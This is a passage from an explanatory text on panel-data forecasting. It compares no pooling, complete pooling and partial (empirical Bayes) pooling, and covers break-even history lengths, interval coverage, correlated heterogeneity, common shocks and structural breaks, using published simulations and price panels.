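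Coverage in Kim's study was lowest for services that almost everyone or almost nobody in a group used. In the most extreme quarter of cases, coverage was 68% with 100 respondents, compared with 92% to 96% in the middle half. Some of the shortfall may be because Kim fitted the model to unweighted responses but compared it with weighted survey results, and the two differed by about two points on average.

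The intervals covered the following year's survey results even less often. Coverage fell from 69% with 50 respondents to 52% with 800. The intervals were for usage rates in the year of the original sample and did not allow for change between years, so they lacked the extra width that shock uncertainty gives a forecast interval.

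## When does pooling help, and when does it fail?

Whether no pooling or complete pooling gives better forecasts depends on how long the histories are and how much the units differ. In the running example, the two are equally accurate after five years of data. Partial pooling has a smaller average error than either at any length of history, as long as its assumptions about the group and the shocks hold.

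### The break-even length of history

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compare the two extremes for regressions whose coefficients differ between units. Their measure is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. In a large panel it is approximately

no pooling: σ² + h_T/T

complete pooling: σ² + Δ

Here h_T is a constant that measures estimation error (not the horizon h), and Δ is the average squared error from using common coefficients for units whose true coefficients differ. More periods shrink h_T/T towards zero, but Δ does not vanish even as N and T grow. Complete pooling has a lower MSFE than no pooling when Δ is smaller than h_T/T, and a higher one when Δ is larger.

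In the running example, the only coefficient is the worker's mean, so h_T = σ², Δ = τ², and the break-even length is T = σ²/τ² = 5. Knowing the group provides as much information as 5 observations. The table shows how much each method adds to the shock variance of 1.

| T | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
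| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Partial pooling improves most on the better of the two extremes, separate estimation and complete pooling, at the break-even point, where both perform equally well. There it halves the added error. With much shorter or longer histories, one of the extremes is almost as good as partial pooling. Pesaran and colleagues also average the separate and fully pooled forecasts. When the coefficients are unrelated to the predictors, the best weight on the separate forecast is Δ/(Δ + h_T/T). At T = 5 this weight is one half, as in the normal model.

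The break-even length changes when the forecast uses predictors. If there is one predictor and it lies κ standard deviations from its past average in the forecast period, h_T is σ²(1 + κ²), because error in the estimated slope now also affects the forecast. At κ = 1, if workers differ only in their levels, Δ stays at 0.2 and the break-even length rises from 5 to 10 observations. If their slopes also differ, with a variance of 0.6, Δ rises to 0.8 and the break-even length falls to 2.5 observations.

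The comparison favours pooling more for intervals than for point forecasts, because without pooling, the size of a unit's shocks must also be estimated from its own data. Complete pooling gives a half-width of 1.80 at every T if the variance estimate includes the differences between workers. Without pooling, the average half-width of a correct interval falls to 1.80 only after about 14 years. Both intervals have 90% average coverage, so the break-even point by average width is about 14 years, compared with five for point forecasts. Complete pooling still covers unusual workers less often, as the previous section showed.

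### Simulations and two panels of prices

Pesaran and colleagues simulated panels of 100 units in which each outcome depended on an intercept, the previous outcome and one other predictor. The next table gives the MSFE relative to no pooling when the predictors were one standard deviation from their averages. The middle method, which economists call *fixed effects*, gives each unit its own intercept but uses the same slopes for all units.

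| Differences between units | T | Complete pooling | Fixed effects | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 20 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Intercepts only | 100 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Intercepts and slopes, moderate | 20 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Intercepts and slopes, moderate | 100 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Intercepts and slopes, large | 20 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| Intercepts and slopes, large | 100 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.00 |

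Empirical Bayes was never worse than no pooling on average, though it was not always the best method. When the predictors were at their averages, complete pooling lowered the MSFE by 14% to 18% at T = 20, even with large differences between units. This is probably because the previous outcome then equalled the unit's own long-run average, so the pooled model still had good information about each unit's level.

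The first panel of real data covers quarterly growth in inflation-adjusted house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas. Each regression used the area's own last growth rate and the averages for nearby areas, the region and the country. The second panel covers monthly inflation in up to 187 components of the US consumer price index. For both panels, Pesaran and colleagues estimated the models on the latest 60 observations and forecast one period ahead, making 128 forecasts per area and up to 599 per price component. They compared eight methods, but only four appear below, so the shares of best and worst results may not add up to 100%.

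| Method | MSFE relative to no pooling | Series where it beat no pooling | Series where it was best | Series where it was worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *House prices* | | | | |
| No pooling | 1.00 | | 1% | 57% |
| Complete pooling | 0.92 | 61% | 12% | 16% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Average of the two extremes | 0.92 | 94% | 16% | 0% |
| *Consumer prices* | | | | |
| No pooling | 1.00 | | 0.5% | 44% |
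| Complete pooling | 0.88 | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.89 | 98% | 39% | 0% |
| Average of the two extremes | 0.93 | 73% | 13% | 0% |

For consumer prices, complete pooling had the lowest average error of these methods but was worse than no pooling for more than half the series. Volatile series have the largest errors and so count most in the average, which means gains on a few of them can outweigh losses on many more stable series. In series-by-series tests, complete pooling was significantly better than no pooling for 35 price components and significantly worse for 60. Empirical Bayes was significantly better than no pooling for 134 and significantly worse for none.

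These gains are about as large as we could expect. By the earlier regression formula, estimating five coefficients from 60 quarters adds about 8% to the variance of a house price forecast, and estimating seven from 60 months adds about 12% for consumer prices. Removing all of this error would lower the MSFE by about 8% for house prices and 10% for consumer prices. Empirical Bayes lowered it by 10% and 11%, so the real estimation error was probably somewhat larger than the formula's estimate.

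If the errors are normal and the intervals have the right width, a 10% lower MSFE makes intervals about 5% narrower. Pesaran and colleagues did not compute intervals, so their results provide no direct evidence about coverage, since a method can centre its intervals accurately and still give every series the wrong width.

### Estimating the gain from pooling

Forecasters often decide whether to pool by testing whether all units have the same coefficients. In a large panel, this test can reject equal coefficients even when pooling would improve the forecasts. Suppose τ² were only 0.05 in a panel of 1,000 workers with five years each. Complete pooling would then add 0.05 to the MSFE, while no pooling would add 0.20. A standard test would still reject equal means about 99.9% of the time.

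Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, instead construct a confidence interval for the difference in MSFE between complete pooling and no pooling. They start from the average squared gap between each unit's separate forecast and its pooled forecast. This gap overstates the true differences, because errors in the separate estimates also spread the forecasts apart. In the running example, it is the variance of the workers' five-year averages:

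τ² + σ²/T = 0.4

Subtracting the sampling variance, σ²/T, once leaves τ², the error that complete pooling adds. Subtracting it again gives τ² − σ²/T, the difference in error between the two methods. This difference is zero in the running example, which is at the break-even point. With τ² = 0.05 it is −0.15, and in a panel of 1,000 workers a 90% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.17 to −0.13, which clearly favours pooling.

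Kutta and colleagues tested 95% confidence intervals on panels of 100 and 500 units with five predictors. When half of the units had different slopes from the other half and the errors were independent, coverage was between 95% and 97%. When all slopes were equal, coverage was about 99%, so the intervals were wider than necessary. The intervals became unreliable when the number of units was large compared with the number of periods and errors persisted from one period to the next. With 500 units and equal slopes, coverage was 87% at 15 periods and about 95% at 30.

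The theory requires shocks that are independent of all the predictors, past and future. That excludes models that use past outcomes as predictors, including those for house and consumer prices above. The method also compares only full pooling and no pooling, so a confidence interval that includes zero does not mean that the choice is unimportant. Partial pooling may help most in that situation.

### When finer groups cannot help

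A forecaster who has decided to pool must still decide whether to use one group or several. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, study this choice for *intermittent demand*, where items such as spare parts have no sales in many periods. They used five panels with over 19,000 series. Their model partially pools the probability of a sale and its typical size.

As in the normal model, the weight on an item's own history is n/(n + φ), where n is the number of observations and φ is the number of observations that the group's information is equivalent to. Pooling helped most where this weight was low. Bai and Chu shortened each history to six periods and compared the model with a version that lacked the shared prior. They scored both by quantile loss, averaged over five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th, so the comparison covers more than point forecasts.

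The shared prior improved the score by 5% on the Auto panel and 12% on the RAF panel, compared with about 1% on each with full histories. On daily data from the M5 forecasting competition, the typical weight on an item's own history was above 0.8 even with 28 days of data. Pooling changed the score on the M5 data by between −1.4% and +0.1%.

Finer groups help only if two conditions hold. The first is that a better group mean must be able to change the forecasts noticeably. With λ for the weight on the unit's own history, Bai and Chu measure this by

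(1 − λ)² τ²

In the running example, pulling each worker's estimate towards the common mean introduces an average squared bias of 0.05 with five years of data. With 20 years, the bias term is only 0.008, because each worker's own record already determines most of the forecast.

The second condition is that each group must contain enough units to estimate how much its members differ. Otherwise the estimated variance within the group is often zero, as in small panels. For a group of n_g units, Bai and Chu derive an approximate condition for this to happen in at most 5% of panels:

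√(n_g − 1) × τ² / (τ² + σ²/T) ≥ 2.33

In the running example, a group needs at least 23 workers. If the groups account for half of the differences between workers, the variance left within each group is 0.1, and each group needs 50. Splitting a panel of 100 workers by occupation could easily create groups that are too small.

Bai and Chu combined measurements of this kind, all taken from a model with a single group, into a screen that estimates the probability that finer groups could improve the score by more than 1%. In simulations, the screen gave a higher probability to a panel with such a gain than to a panel without one in 82% to 84% of comparisons. It was less reliable when old data were discounted at rates not used to build the screen. In four of the five real panels, even the correct groups would have improved the score by at most 0.6%, and the actual gains were no larger.

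On the fifth panel, Carparts, correct groups could have improved the score by 1.7% to 2.0%, but the groups the method found gave no gain. With full histories, even the single shared prior made forecasts 2.2% worse. Bai and Chu consider the screen reliable for ruling out finer groups, but not for showing that finer groups will help.

### Coefficients that depend on the predictors

Suppose that workers in better-paid occupations also work longer hours. Across workers, 100 extra hours a year go with $4,000 more in earnings, but a worker who adds 100 hours earns only $2,000 more. A model with one intercept and one slope for everyone cannot separate these two effects. If it uses the slope across workers, its forecasts are good as long as people keep their usual hours. For a worker who adds 200 hours, the forecast is $4,000 too high. If shocks to earnings have a standard deviation of $4,000, a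 90% interval covers that worker's earnings only 74% of the time.

This problem, *correlated heterogeneity*, arises in almost any panel where persistence differs between units. Pesaran and colleagues show why with a simple autoregression. Series with high persistence wander further from their mean, so they have more influence on a pooled estimate. In one of their examples, persistence is spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.95, with an average of 0.45, but complete pooling gives an estimate of 0.62.

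When persistence differs across units, pooled intervals are too wide for some units and too narrow for others. If all shocks have the same variance, complete pooling gives every unit the average long-run variance. At long horizons, the pooled 90% interval is 22% too wide for a unit with average persistence and covers 96% of its outcomes. For a unit with a persistence of 0.9, it covers only 67%.

Partial pooling of the coefficients reduces the problem because each unit's own data can correct the common estimate. In Pesaran and colleagues' simulations with 20 periods and moderate differences, a correlation of 0.5 between slopes and predictors raised the relative MSFE of complete pooling from 0.87 to 0.89. The relative MSFE of empirical Bayes stayed at 0.85, although its formula assumes no such correlation. A forecaster can also let the common distribution depend on each unit's starting value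 or average predictor. In the hours example, a worker's expected level would then depend on that worker's usual hours, and the slope would measure only the effect of a change in that worker's hours.

### Groups with different means

Now suppose that 95% of workers have the same true level and the other 5% are specialists who earn $8,000 more. The overall mean is $400 above the majority's level, and no worker's true level equals it. The between-unit variance is 0.19, nearly the same as in the running example, so the normal model moves every estimate about halfway to that mean.

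For a specialist with five years of data, the forecast is on average $3,900 too low, and the 90% interval covers only 76% of outcomes, compared with 91% for everyone else. Average coverage is still 90%, so checking it would not reveal the problem. If the forecaster knew who the specialists were and pooled within each occupation, every worker's interval would be about 5% narrower and cover 90% of outcomes.

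Widely separated groups cause a different problem. In the earlier example of two equal groups near $40,000 and $56,000, the normal model estimates a very large τ², so it hardly pools at all. Coverage falls only slightly, but the intervals are about 7% wider than they would be with pooling within each group.

The 100,000 series in the M4 competition data are extremely varied, with recording intervals from an hour to a year. According to *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020), simple pooled models, including a linear model with the same 12 coefficients for every series, forecast these data worse than separate models for each series did. The remedies tried in the paper were to fit a pooled model within each recording frequency, or to give a more flexible pooled model information about each series.

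When the groups are unknown, a forecaster can use a model with clusters, but wrong clusters can make forecasts worse than a single group would. Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, guard against this by splitting the data into three successive periods:

1. Fit one model to all series and one to each provisional cluster, using the first period.
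2. Move each series to the cluster whose model forecasts it best in the second period, refit the cluster models on the first period, and repeat until the clusters settle.
3. If a cluster's own model forecasts its members worse in the second period than the general model does, use the general model for that cluster.
4. Use the third period only once, to measure the final accuracy.

The method can group series by quantile losses, so the forecaster can choose clusters that improve the endpoints of intervals as well as their centres.

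### Shock variances forced to be equal

Unequal shock variances mattered more than unequal coefficients in the panels of earners and young firms. Assuming a common variance mainly affects coverage, which becomes too high for steady workers and too low for volatile ones.

Forcing the variances to be equal also misplaces the centres of the intervals. Suppose shocks have a standard deviation of $2,000 for half of the workers and $6,000 for the other half, and true levels differ as in the running example. After five years, a steady worker's own average should get a weight of 0.80 and a volatile worker's a weight of 0.31. A model with a single shock variance gives both a weight of 0.44. It therefore pulls steady workers' estimates much too far towards the group average and leaves too much good or bad luck in volatile workers' estimates.

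The remedy is to pool the variances partially. Where the size of shocks changes over time, as in the monthly inflation data, the model also needs time-varying volatility.

### Shocks that hit everyone

The calculations so far treat workers' shocks as independent, but a recession lowers many incomes in the same year. Suppose that the shocks of any two workers have a correlation r. The variance of the average shock across N workers is then

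σ² [r + (1 − r)/N]

With r = 0.1, the average shock of 1,000 workers varies as much as that of ten independent workers, and adding more workers hardly reduces that variation. Estimates of the group mean are therefore less precise than they would be with N independent workers. This has little effect on the interval for one worker's earnings next year, because most of the uncertainty comes from that worker's own shock. In the running example, setting r = 0.1 widens the correct interval by less than 1%.

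The effect on coverage in any particular year is much larger, because the intervals for different units miss in the same years. The next table is for partial pooling with T = 5. A bad year is one in which the common part of the shock is two standard deviations below its average.

| Correlation between workers | Independent workers that a very large panel is worth | Coverage when the common shock is zero | Coverage in a bad year |
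|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 92% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 95% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 97% | 66% |

Over many years, coverage still averages about 90%, so little changes for someone interested in a single worker. But a bank that lends to thousands of workers cannot rely on its losses averaging out. With 1,000 workers and r = 0.1, assuming independence makes the interval for their average shock only a tenth as wide as it should be.

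Pesaran and colleagues note that their results for pooled and Bayesian forecasts assume at most weak dependence between units. When units move together more strongly, the model has to include that common movement, as Müller and Watson's model does with common factors. If the common movement is unpredictable, a factor cannot narrow the intervals for single units, but it still gives intervals for the whole group the right width.

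### Structural change

Pooling data from more units does not correct for a change that affects all of them after the data were collected. Suppose every worker's true level falls by $4,000 just after the fifth year. The 90% interval for the next year then covers 76% of outcomes without pooling and 75% with partial pooling. Pooling doesn't help because the group mean is estimated from the same five years, so it is also too high.

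A change during the observed years also affects the width of the intervals. If the fall comes after the third year, each worker's earnings look more variable than they are, and the estimated shock variance is on average 30% too high. The intervals are then about 14% too wide and still centre on a level that is too high.

A panel makes it easier to detect a change that has already happened. The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) reports that, with enough units, a forecaster can date a common change precisely even when only one observation comes before or after it. In the running example, it is hard to tell from one year's earnings whether a single worker's level has fallen by $4,000, because an ordinary shock is that large. With 1,000 independent workers, the gap between the new year's average and the average of the previous five years has a standard error of only about $140.

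Common shocks largely remove this advantage. According to the survey, with strong common factors, the estimated date no longer gets more precise as N grows. If r is 0.1, the standard error of the gap is $1,400 instead of $140. A fall of $4,000 would still be unusual, but after one year the forecaster could not be sure whether it reflected a lasting change or a severe recession.

One remedy is to weight old observations less. Bai and Chu multiply an observation's weight by a factor w for every period of age, and use the same weights to estimate the shared prior. With w = 0.95, a history of any length counts as at most 20 observations. The group therefore always keeps some influence, and pooling matters more than it would with the full history. But the averages are also noisier, which makes it harder to measure how much units differ. In the M5 data, discounting old observations improved the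 score in a validation period by about 9%, compared with 0.6% from using finer groups.

Discounting helps after a change, but it cannot account for future changes. An interval that does so needs a model of how often changes occur and how large they are, such as Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's model of stock returns.

### Checks before pooling

A forecaster can look for most of these problems before choosing a model. The numbers below are for the running example with 1,000 workers.

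1. *Is there much to gain?* Subtract the sampling variance of a unit's average from the variance of the averages across units to estimate τ². Then compare σ²/τ² with T. If T is many times larger, pooling the means will change little. With few units the estimate of τ² is itself unreliable.
2. *Are the shocks equally large?* Compute each unit's sample variance. If all workers have normal shocks of the same size, the standard deviation of these variances across workers is about 71% of their mean. If half of the workers have shocks of $2,000 and half have $6,000, it is about 121%. Heavy-tailed shocks also raise the figure.
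3. *Do the coefficients depend on the predictors?* Plot each unit's estimated level and slope against its starting value and its average predictors. A clear relationship belongs in the common distribution.
4. *Are there distinct groups?* Plot the units' averages and look for separate peaks or a small cluster far from the rest. Before splitting the panel, check that each group would be large enough.
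5. *Do units move together?* Average the outcomes of all units in each period. If shocks are independent, the yearly averages of 1,000 workers have a standard deviation of only about $130. A standard deviation of $1,000 would imply a correlation of about 0.06 between workers.
6. *Has the process changed?* *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) describes a program, xtbreak, that detects and dates changes in coefficients, even when errors are related across units and over time. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) suggests a simpler method for panels with many units, which is to estimate the coefficients separately in each period and test whether neighbouring estimates differ.

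The most direct check is to hold back the last few periods and forecast them with no pooling, partial pooling and complete pooling. The forecaster can then compare interval scores and coverage, both overall and for groups such as occupations or the most volatile units, because overall coverage alone would not have shown the problem with the specialists.

The forecaster needs to hold back more than one period for testing, because intervals miss together in bad years and a single year could make a good model look poor or a poor model look good. In their test of forecast accuracy, Pesaran and colleagues average the difference in squared errors between two forecasts across all units in each period. They then judge the result by how much that average varies over time, so a recession that hits 1,000 workers counts as one event instead of 1,000.
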